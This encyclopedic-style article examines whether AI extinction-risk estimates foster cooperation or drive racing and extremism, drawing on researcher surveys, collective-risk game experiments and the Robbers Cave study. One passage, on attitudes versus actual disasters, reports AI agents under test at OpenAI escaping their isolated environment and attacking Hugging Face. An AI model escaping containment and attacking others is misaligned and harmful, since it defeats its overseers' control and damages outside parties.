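# Extinction-risk estimates and coordination: whether fear of catastrophe unites people or drives conflict and extremism

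## The argument that a stated risk of extinction will bring people to cooperate

An extinction-risk estimate is a stated probability that some cause will end humanity, or permanently disempower it, usually by a given date. People who publish such estimates often hope that companies, parties and governments that agree on little else will work together against a danger that threatens them all. Critics expect fear to turn groups against each other, push rival powers to race, and lead a few individuals to decide that violence is justified. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the clearest current case for both sides, partly because some of the warnings come from the people who build the systems.

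The best-known of these warnings is a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety announced on 30 May 2023 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three direct competitors, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which is presumably one reason so many rivals could sign it. The aim stated in its preamble was to "open up discussion", as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further in the press release, saying that reducing the risk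 "will require global action" and citing cooperation over nuclear war as proof that the world can manage it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use an estimate of extinction risk to argue for a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They consider this unacceptable because governments already demand strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry. They therefore propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above a fixed amount of computation. They argue that one country would gain little by acting alone, and guess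 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

AI developers who fear the outcome but keep going say they are "stuck in a collective action problem", a situation in which everyone gains if enough people contribute, but each is tempted to leave it to the others. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving says that firms overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally. Irving has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half.

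### The four premises

Neither Hendrycks nor Scher and colleagues spell out how a published warning turns into an agreement. The route needs roughly these steps:

1. Publishing an estimate raises perceived risk, meaning how likely and how severe people take the danger to be.
2. People who perceive a greater risk act to reduce it.
3. Because the threat is shared, they act jointly, across the lines that normally divide them.
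4. The harmful side effects of the alarm are small compared with what the joint action achieves.

A stated probability of extinction can affect what people believe, how they act and whom their actions target, but evidence about one of these steps settles little about the next. A poll may show that an estimate frightened people without showing what they did about it, or to whom.

The third premise depends on the idea of a shared threat, meaning a danger that would harm all the groups in question rather than a danger that one group poses to another. An asteroid on course for Earth is clearly a shared threat. AI is less clearly one. A system that escaped human control would presumably not spare the country that built it, but whoever builds it will have competitors. Scher and colleagues also list dangers that one group poses to another, such as mass surveillance and military capabilities that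 tempt a state to strike first. A government that hears "advanced AI could be catastrophic" can reasonably take this to mean either kind of danger.

The argument may not need the general public, since a handful of executives and two governments could do most of what Scher and colleagues want. Several of those executives already accept the first premise. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him. Both believed the danger was real and built AI anyway. If they are typical, persuading more people of the danger won't do much to change what executives like them do, and the argument depends mostly on its third premise.

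### The opposing argument

Critics can grant the first two premises. They argue that alarmed people do act, but as members of the groups they already belong to.

One worry is that belief in a high extinction-risk estimate will become a matter of political loyalty. Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation, which is growing disagreement about policy, from affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of political opponents. Two camps can disagree sharply about AI regulation and still negotiate. But once believing a high estimate marks a person as belonging to one side, the other side has a reason to reject the estimate regardless of the evidence, and every new warning deepens the split.

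If the danger depends on who builds the technology first, a higher risk estimate also makes it more urgent for the careful side to win the race, and each side tends to regard itself as the careful one. Scher and colleagues list a plan to "race ahead while slowing opponents" among the responses to AI risk that others have proposed.

The most serious worry is that a stated risk of extinction could lead someone to violence. Extremism here means the belief that one's group can survive or succeed only through hostile action against another group. Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to support or commit violence for a cause. Researchers have to measure support for violence separately from violent acts, because far more people express support than act. A 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths in a population of roughly eight billion, and almost any harm to a laboratory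 or its staff looks small by comparison. Advocates of a treaty find the risk intolerable because of this arithmetic, but a would-be attacker can use it to justify violence. An attack also takes only one person, whereas a treaty must bind nearly every capable developer.

This argument assumes that governments will take an estimate seriously enough to race each other but not enough to negotiate, and that the few people who turn violent would not have found another cause. Either assumption could be wrong. Also, if the danger is real and nobody states it, the race may continue anyway, with less chance that anyone stops it.

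### What the estimates look like

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. They asked 1,321 of them a general question: how likely is it that progress in AI will lead to human extinction, or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity? The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, a gap which indicates that a minority gave very high answers and pulled the mean up. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

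Much of this detail did not reach the public. In January 2024, news outlets reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey question had also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest round in December 2024 but published them in September 2026. The Hungarian financial site Portfolio summarised them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had moved only to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, according to the quartiles Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Only about a tenth of the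 researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list.

One result from the same survey casts doubt on the second and third premises. When asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the researchers chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. This may be partly because the people who want to speed up see little risk. But if the same researchers answered both questions, at least one in six gave the worst outcomes a 10% chance or more and still did not prefer a slower pace.

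Individuals' estimates vary even more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing sceptic, at less than 0.01%. Second-hand lists need care because they can disagree about the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, whereas *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%.

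### What the numbers depend on

Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Amodei's 10–25% refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which is broader than the extinction Hubinger refers to. A forecasting tournament put human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since asked about a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave it 70%. These figures don't contradict each other, but a newspaper could report any of them as "the risk from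 AI".

Some estimates are also conditional on the technology arriving. Scher and colleagues cite the 2023 survey, in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. The overall risk is that conditional estimate multiplied by the chance that someone develops such AI. For a person who gives a 10% conditional estimate and an even chance of such AI by some date, this implies a risk of only about 5% from AI developed by then.

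*The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that risk estimates are highly sensitive to assumptions about how institutions will respond and how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A forecaster who expects governments to step in will give a lower number than one who assumes they won't. An estimate may therefore already include some of the cooperation its publisher hopes it will bring about, and few people who state a figure say whether theirs does.

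Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked. Those people had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, so the gap cannot be attributed to differences of opinion alone. Kauk asked 241 AI language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably echo published polls. A person who asks a chatbot may therefore get the impression of a consensus that human experts do not have.

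Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree largely about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract and compare the two camps' arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. About 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts and 11% concerned values. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose own estimate is 99.9%, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. This evidence suggests that the dispute is still mostly issue polarisation, at least among podcast guests, though Koçak and colleagues warn that it may become a conflict of identity and value. Their method compares stated reasons, so it cannot detect how much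 the two camps dislike each other.

Two groups can agree on the risk of extinction and still draw opposite conclusions. Suppose two rival laboratories both put it at 10%. The first thinks the risk is the same whoever builds the system and zero if nobody does, so it proposes that both stop. The second thinks the risk is 5% if it builds the system itself and 15% if its careless rival does. It gives each an even chance of getting there first, which averages to 10%, and concludes that it must win. It would gain from a treaty that both sides honoured, but if it stops and the rival cheats, it faces a 15% risk. On extinction risk alone, it should sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below two-thirds, because two-thirds of 15% is the 10% it faces by racing. Doubling all the extinction risks would not change that threshold, so a more frightening estimate of this kind would not change the laboratory's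 decision, though a reliable way of catching cheats might.

### Attitudes, behaviour and actual disasters

Most of the evidence that the public has absorbed these warnings comes from polls. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the blog SmarterArticles, in *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who sincerely fears extinction might still use a chatbot, because this is a collective action problem and one person who gives up chatbots changes the risk by practically nothing. The poll measures attitudes, and respondents sacrifice nothing by saying that humanity may die out. Support for the second premise would have to come from actions that take effort or sacrifice, such as votes, donations,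 or resignations like that of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race.

An estimate also differs from a disaster that people can see. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and outside investigators could establish that about 700 agents took part. Nobody can investigate a 10% chance of extinction in that way, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to cooperate. Researchers have studied how people respond to a common danger during floods, earthquakes and epidemics. Their findings support the third premise only to the extent that people respond to a forecast as they do to a disaster they are living through.

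## How the probability of disaster changes the incentive to cooperate

Researchers can use a collective-risk dilemma to study how people respond to a forecast. In this experiment, a group must reach a contribution target or face a known probability of losing the money its members have left. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the standard version in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They had climate change in mind, but the same structure fits other dangers that a group can avert only if enough of its members contribute.

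Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and everyone then sees what the others paid. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, players keep whatever they did not pay in. If it falls short, they lose the rest of their money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. The experimenters fix this probability and announce it at the start of the game.

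### The arithmetic of paying and not paying

The target is half of the group's money, so a fair share is €2 a round, or €20 in all. A player who pays this share keeps €20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) euros, where p is the probability of loss. These amounts are equal when p is 0.5.

| Chance of loss if the group misses €120 | Kept after a fair share, if the group succeeds | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
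|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

More generally, a group gains from meeting its target when the probability of disaster is larger than the fraction of its money that the target requires. If the target had been €24 instead of €120, a 10% risk would have been enough to break even.

Even with a 90% chance of disaster, everyone paying nothing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. One player can pay at most €40, a third of the target, so a lone contributor loses money without reducing the risk. But everyone paying €20 is also an equilibrium. If the other five have paid a total of €100, the sixth can pay €20 and keep €20, or pay nothing and keep an average of €4.

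The game also has unequal equilibria. At a 90% risk of disaster, a player whose payment decides the outcome gains by paying anything up to €36, so four players could pay €30 each while two pay nothing. Every player would prefer to be one of the two, which gives them a reason to hold back even when they all want the group to succeed.

When the probability of disaster is 90%, the game is close to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and not to cooperate otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. A warning that everyone hears might therefore help in an assurance game by giving people some confidence that others will cooperate, but in a prisoner's dilemma that confidence only makes it safer to free-ride.

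How confident a player must be that the others will pay depends on p, the risk of loss. Suppose the other five will either all pay their €20 or pay so little that the group misses its target whatever this player does. A player who pays €20 keeps €20 if the others pay and expects 20(1 − p) if they don't. A player who pays nothing expects 40(1 − p) either way. Paying is better when the chance that the others pay is above (1 − p)/p, which is 67% at a 60% risk of loss and 11% at a 90% risk. When the risk is below 50%, paying is worse even if the player is certain that the others will pay.

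A greater danger makes it worth taking a chance on partners one barely trusts, which is probably the best theoretical case for publishing a high estimate. Doubling every risk did not change the incentives of the two rival laboratories described earlier, because they were comparing one extinction risk with another. Here a contribution costs a fixed sum of money, so contributing becomes more worthwhile as the risk grows.

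### What players did

As the theory predicts, groups almost never cooperated when they had no financial reason to. But half of the groups still failed when the risk of loss was 90%, even though every player would have been far better off if the group had succeeded. Most of these groups missed the target by a small amount, which left their members worse off than if nobody had contributed. A player who had paid €18 of their €40 into a group that missed the target could expect to keep €2.20, compared with €4 in a group that never tried.

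*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) simulated populations of players in which successful strategies spread. Players who contributed steadily lost out to those who contributed nothing in the first half of the game and made up their share in the second. When the risk of disaster was high, the simulated groups still reached the target more than 80% of the time. Waiting does require everyone to know when the last round is, however, and few extinction estimates give a date that precise. When the common account earned enough interest, making early contributions worth more toward the target than late ones, contributions moved to the first half.

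The 50% success rate at high risk did not hold in another experiment. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% condition with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. All 24 groups reached the target by paying more than the fair share in the early rounds. It isn't clear why they did so much better, but the stated risk was identical, so probability alone does not predict whether a group will cooperate.

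Vicens and colleagues also ran 26 groups in which players started with between €20 and €60. These groups all succeeded too, but the poorest players gave 71.4% of their money and the richest 46.6%. Unequal groups have done worse in other experiments. In one that the paper summarises, groups with two sizes of endowment reached the target less often until the experimenters let players announce their intentions. The paper also cites Burton-Chellew and colleagues, who varied the risk as well as the money and found that cooperation fell when the rich faced less risk. This suggests that cooperation may be harder to achieve against any danger that the best-resourced parties think they could escape. Extinction should be an exception, since wealth would presumably protect no one, but only if the wealthy believe that.

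*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) found that communication made groups considerably more likely to succeed. The experiment put 351 students in Kunming, China, into groups of 3, 7 or 11, with a 50% chance of loss. Some groups could answer up to five anonymous yes/no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target. With communication, the success rate rose from a little over 50% to over 90% in groups of 3, from above 30% to about 60% in groups of 7, and from around 10% to around 20% in groups of 11. The medium and large conditions had only eight groups each, so one more success would have shifted a rate by 12.5 percentage points, but the pattern held in two replications.

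One question asked players whether they would lose their money if the group missed the target. The true chance was 50%, and 60.6% of answers were yes. Wang and colleagues suggest that "a healthy dose of unwarranted fear" may promote action. This is weak evidence that exaggerating a risk promotes action. A player who believes the chance is exactly 50% can answer yes or no, so the figure doesn't measure how likely players thought the loss was. Only the communicating groups answered the questions, so it is unknown whether the silent groups were any less afraid.

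### Risk and group size in an evolutionary model

Most real dilemmas involve more than six people, and they learn from each other. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models a large population whose members repeatedly form groups of N to play a simplified game. A cooperator gives up a fraction c of their endowment and a defector gives nothing. If a group has fewer than M cooperators, its members lose what they have with probability r. People tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the fraction of cooperators, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(fC − fD), where fC and fD are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors.

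A contribution changes the outcome only when exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute. Cooperators therefore become more common when the chance of this is greater than c/r, the ratio of cost to risk. With no risk, this never happens and cooperation dies out. With enough risk, there are two critical levels of cooperation. Below the lower one, cooperators are too rare for their contributions to matter, and they disappear. Above it, cooperation grows until it settles at the higher level, where cooperators are common enough that an extra one is usually unnecessary.

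In groups of six that need three contributors, where contributing costs a tenth of the endowment, the chance that one person's contribution decides the outcome is never more than about 35%. Cooperation can therefore survive only if the risk of disaster is above roughly 29%. At a 50% risk, cooperation spreads once about 20% of people cooperate and settles at about 63%. At a 100% risk, it spreads once about 12% cooperate and settles at about 74%. A higher perceived risk therefore helps, but cooperation still needs an initial core of cooperators. In small populations, random changes of behaviour can supply that core.

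Larger groups do worse in the model because each contribution is less likely to decide whether the group succeeds. If half the members must contribute, one member's contribution has at most a 44% chance of being decisive in a group of four, and at most 12% in a group of 48. At the same cost of contributing, the risk of disaster must exceed about 23% in the small group and about 86% in the large one for contributing to be worthwhile. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local agreements may work better than world summits.

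That conclusion is harder to apply to extinction. In the model, each group faces its own disaster and is safe if it meets its target, whatever happens elsewhere. But two countries that agree to stop dangerous AI development are not safe if a third continues. The finding that small groups do better still applies, and it favours an agreement among the few states and companies able to build the most dangerous systems.

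Santos and Pacheco held the risk fixed, but people usually worry less once a problem seems to be under control. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) models this by letting perceived risk fall as more groups succeed. The simulated population still spent most of its time in a state where about 83% of rich countries and 78% of poor ones cooperated, with perceived risk below 10%. A fixed risk would have had to be above 25% to produce as much success. If the model is right, a low risk estimate can coexist with a lot of cooperation, because the cooperation keeps the estimate low. But success dropped when the rich countries' sense of danger faded quickly after early progress.

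### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Everyone in the original game knows that €120 guarantees safety, but real groups seldom know how much effort is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether this uncertainty matters more than uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be.

Four hundred students in Magdeburg, Germany, played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players made nonbinding proposals for the group total and nonbinding pledges of how much they would contribute. Some groups did not know the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, and some did not know the threshold, which could be anywhere from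 100 to 200 chips. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought their chips.

| What the group knew | Average total proposed | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

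The average threshold and the average loss were the same in all four conditions, but the outcomes were very different because the players' incentives differed. With a known threshold, a player who buys none of their 15 chips saves €5.25 overall but causes everyone, including themselves, to lose €15. With an unknown threshold, no single chip is certain to prevent the loss. Past the hundredth chip, each one lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to every player. With the €0.05 return, a chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, but it costs €1 once the cheap chips are gone. The group does best if every member buys these chips, but each member does better by not buying them, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

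Players also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In the two conditions with an unknown threshold, 82% and 75% bought fewer than they had pledged, although their groups had proposed higher totals. A joint public statement about extinction risk is more like a proposal in this game than a purchase. It requires little of the signatories, and proposals were highest in the groups that went on to fail.

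Barrett and Dannenberg's players could still cooperate when they were unsure about the size of the loss. But even the smallest possible loss, €10, was nearly twice what a player could save by not paying, so all of them had reason to cooperate however large the loss turned out to be. The experiment didn't test what happens when some players think the loss may be close to zero, as some AI researchers do.

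*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested whether reducing uncertainty about the threshold helps groups cooperate. Its theory implied that cooperation is likely when uncertainty is below a certain level and unlikely above it. Groups facing wide uncertainty almost always failed to avoid disaster, while those facing a narrow range often avoided it. The range must be quite narrow, though, because with the stakes of the 2012 experiment, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, or roughly 150 plus or minus 8.

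Experts may not agree on the odds of disaster. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold. They did worse when they knew only the probabilities of different thresholds, and worst when they did not know the probabilities either. Early and credible commitments by members helped.

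AI is much closer to this last condition. Governments and companies can't learn from an extinction-risk estimate how much restraint would prevent the disaster. Nobody knows how much computation, or what level of capability, would be too much. A more precise extinction estimate wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, but research that located dangerous capabilities more exactly might.

Governments can also set a threshold themselves. The limit on computation that Scher and colleagues propose would be known, even though the point at which disaster would occur is not. Crossing the limit would not automatically bring disaster, so the members would have to attach a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it. When each country would lose more from trade restrictions than it would gain by free-riding,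 each wants to join as long as the others do, which makes the situation an assurance game again. On this view, countries cooperate mostly because of the treaty's design, and fear of the disaster mainly gives them a reason to negotiate a treaty.

The risk of disaster may fall gradually with every contribution, with no threshold. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) analyses this situation. In its simplest case, the risk falls in a straight line from 100% when nobody pays to zero when everybody gives everything. The group would do best if each member gave half of their endowment, but in equilibrium each member of a group of d players gives only 1/(d + 1) of it. Six players with €40 each would therefore give a seventh, or about €5.70 each, leaving an 86% risk. Each would expect to keep about €4.90, compared with €10 if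 everyone gave half. Although the players know exactly how large the risk is, cooperation is undermined because each contribution reduces it only slightly.

This may describe AI safety better than a sharp threshold does, since most safety measures probably lower the risk a bit without eliminating it. If so, the more relevant number for a decision-maker is how much their own action would reduce the risk, which headline estimates don't include.

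### Norms and experience

All of these calculations assume that people care mainly about their expected payoff, which may be wrong. Szekely and colleagues studied how social norms develop by having participants play a collective-risk game once a day for 28 days. Each day they reshuffled 150 people into new groups of six and asked them what they thought they should contribute, what they expected others to contribute, and what they believed others thought was right. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, reanalysed these data along with three other long experiments from Spain and China. Material payoff had the least weight in people's decisions, expectations about others had more, and people's own sense of what they ought to do tended to have the most.

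If that holds outside the laboratory, a published probability may influence people more by changing what they consider decent behaviour than by changing their calculations. A warning signed by the heads of rival companies could in principle make people feel more obliged to cooperate, though seeing the same companies carry on as before could weaken that sense of obligation.

People also learn from whether disasters happen. *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses* (Köke, Lange and Nicklisch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 280 students in Hamburg played a repeated game in groups of four. In each period the group faced a 50% chance that every member would lose 20 tokens, and each player could pay 5 tokens to protect the group. In some groups each payment cut the probability of the loss by 10 percentage points, and in others it cut the size of the loss by 4 tokens. The expected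 benefit was the same, but players chose to pay 59% of the time when paying reduced the probability and 38% of the time when it reduced the damage. This is mildly encouraging for campaigns against extinction, which nearly always aim to reduce a probability.

Less encouragingly, players who had cooperated were more likely to stop after a loss, perhaps because their payment seemed wasted, although players who had not cooperated were more likely to start. When no loss occurred, both kinds of player tended to keep doing what they had done before. Until an extinction happens, people who take no precautions will keep finding that nothing went wrong, and people who warn of one will have no harmless version to offer as evidence. Smaller accidents might provide some of that evidence. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the original game, told IPS that groups that failed could play again and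 get better at reaching the goal. Humanity can also try again and improve after accidents it survives.

### From the laboratory to extinction estimates

In nearly all these experiments, the players accept the probability of loss because the experimenters set it. Nobody can set the probability of extinction, and people's estimates of it differ enormously. In the original game, a group can still succeed despite some disagreement. Suppose four of the six players believe the chance of loss is 90% and two believe it is 10%. The two should be willing to pay up to €4 each, so the group can still reach €120 if the other four pay €28 each. If four players believe the chance is 10% and only two believe it is 90%, the group would pay at most €88 and fail.

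The worried players can rescue the group only because a contribution counts the same whoever makes it. Restraint in AI development doesn't work like this. If one reckless project is enough to cause the disaster, a cautious company cannot make up for it by being twice as cautious. It has to persuade the sceptics to hold back, pay them to do so, or stop them.

The latest median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, 10%, is also not comparable to the 10% condition in which every group failed, because those players had to give up half of their money to be safe. The incentive to prevent a disaster depends on how much people must give up relative to what is at stake. Someone who thinks that slowing AI down would sacrifice 1% of what extinction would destroy should find a 10% risk more than enough reason to do it, provided the slowdown would remove most of that risk. Someone who expects advanced AI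 to cure most diseases may think a slowdown would sacrifice much more. Two people can therefore accept the same estimate and arithmetic and still disagree about whether to slow AI down.

People facing a real risk of extinction might cooperate either more or less than players in these games do. They might take far more care when their lives are at risk than when they could lose €40. But a player whose group misses the target bears a sixth of the group's loss, while an executive who gambles with extinction would bear only a tiny share of the loss and keep much of the profit from going ahead. The games also offer no private prize for finishing first.

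When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with volunteers from 33 countries, success rates were nearly the same as with Chinese students alone. That suggests cultural difference by itself is not much of an obstacle to cooperation, but the volunteers were anonymous students answering questions on a screen, with no history of conflict between them.

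## Whether a common danger unites divided groups

In 1954, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues studied boys during a three-week stay at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They made two groups of the boys dislike each other, then tried to reconcile them. Unlike most players in collective-risk games, the boys therefore had a quarrel to overcome. The experiment is probably the best-known evidence for the argument's third premise, that people who share a danger will act together across the lines that normally divide them.

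### The camp at Robbers Cave

Twenty-two boys took part, according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) report in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that they chose well-adjusted boys of the same age who did not know each other and came from stable middle-class families in one city. They did this so that nobody could attribute the results to differences in background or to a few troubled children. The researchers who watched the boys posed as camp counsellors.

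In the first stage, the two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, lived apart and worked on tasks that needed every member. Each group developed leaders, rules and places it claimed. In the second stage, the staff ran a tournament with prizes that only one group could win. The groups soon insulted each other, fought and raided each other's cabins, and the boys became more loyal to their own group. When the staff took them all to a crowded public beach, each group kept almost entirely to itself.

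In the third stage, the groups first ate in the same dining room and watched a film in the same hall, but they used these occasions to trade abuse. The staff then introduced superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and cannot ignore, but neither can reach alone. The water supply failed, neither group could afford a film they all wanted to see, and the truck meant to fetch food would not start when everyone was hungry. The boys worked together on each problem, and hostility gradually fell. Sherif, in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, based this conclusion on observation, on whom the boys named as friends, and on how they rated the other group.

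A superordinate goal is different from a common enemy. Sherif had used a common enemy at a camp in 1949, and it worked, but he left it out in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". However, according to the website Age of the Sage, the staff at the 1954 camp blamed the water failure on "vandals", so the boys may have thought they faced hostile outsiders as well as thirst.

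Extinction risk fits only part of Sherif's definition. Averting it may well be beyond any one company or country, but most people find the risk easy to ignore. There is also no equivalent of the truck starting, and the boys needed several such successes before their hostility faded. AI companies and governments would also have to cooperate while still competing, which the staff didn't ask of the boys during the tournament.

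Later archival work casts doubt on how naturally this happened. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) describes going through Sherif's papers and talking to the former campers about six decades later. According to Australian Book Review, her book reconstructs how the research team engineered the group dynamics through its interventions. The book also describes a nearly identical study from 1953, which Sherif aborted and then suppressed when it failed to go to plan. He did list that study in his own article, but he drew his conclusions from the other two camps.

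Sherif tried superordinate goals only in 1954, so the finding comes from a single pair of groups of boys, with adults controlling their water, food and transport. It shows that such goals can end a recent feud under close management. It is much weaker evidence that rivals will reconcile on their own when a common problem appears.

### Common identity as the mechanism

Later psychologists proposed the common ingroup identity model to explain why shared goals might reduce hostility. In this model, people belong to several groups at once and favour whoever shares the membership they currently have in mind. A Democrat who is thinking of herself as an American may see a Republican as one of her own. Kaiser and Seier (2023), in *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?*, distinguish this route, which doesn't require an enemy, from a second in which people unite against whoever is threatening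 them.

Researchers usually test these ideas with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party is a standard measure of affective polarisation. Kaiser and Seier cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky in which reminding Americans of their national identity narrowed this gap by 5.6 degrees.

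Such reminders can also backfire. Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, cite a study in which prompting Republican and Democratic women to identify with each other as women increased bias between the two groups. The proposed explanation is that the two sides understood this shared identity differently. An opponent's appeal to it can then sound like an attempt to define it.

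Warnings of human extinction appeal to people as humans, an identity everyone shares. But people can disagree about what serves humanity as easily as about what it means to be American. Those who want to speed up AI and those who want to stop it can each believe that they are on humanity's side and that the others are not.

### Enemies and natural threats

The danger from an enemy depends on what other people may do, while a drought or an epidemic is dangerous whatever a rival does. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, Barclay and Benard (2020) expected people to cooperate more against an enemy than against a threat of the second kind, because a loss to an enemy is also the enemy's gain and a strong response may deter the next attack.

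They tested this on 120 people at the University of Guelph in Canada, in 40 groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, players received 50 or 80 lab dollars and chose how much to pay into a group fund. Every dollar in the fund paid 50 cents to each member, so a contributor got back half what they put in. Each round also had its own risk of group failure, from 0 to 100%, and a failure wiped out everyone's earnings for that round and the one before. Each dollar in the fund reduced the risk by half a percentage point.

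All groups played by the same rules, but half read that their firm might go bankrupt in an uncertain economy, and half read that rival firms might out-compete it. Less than 6% of the wording differed. Players who read about rivals contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money (p = 0.029).

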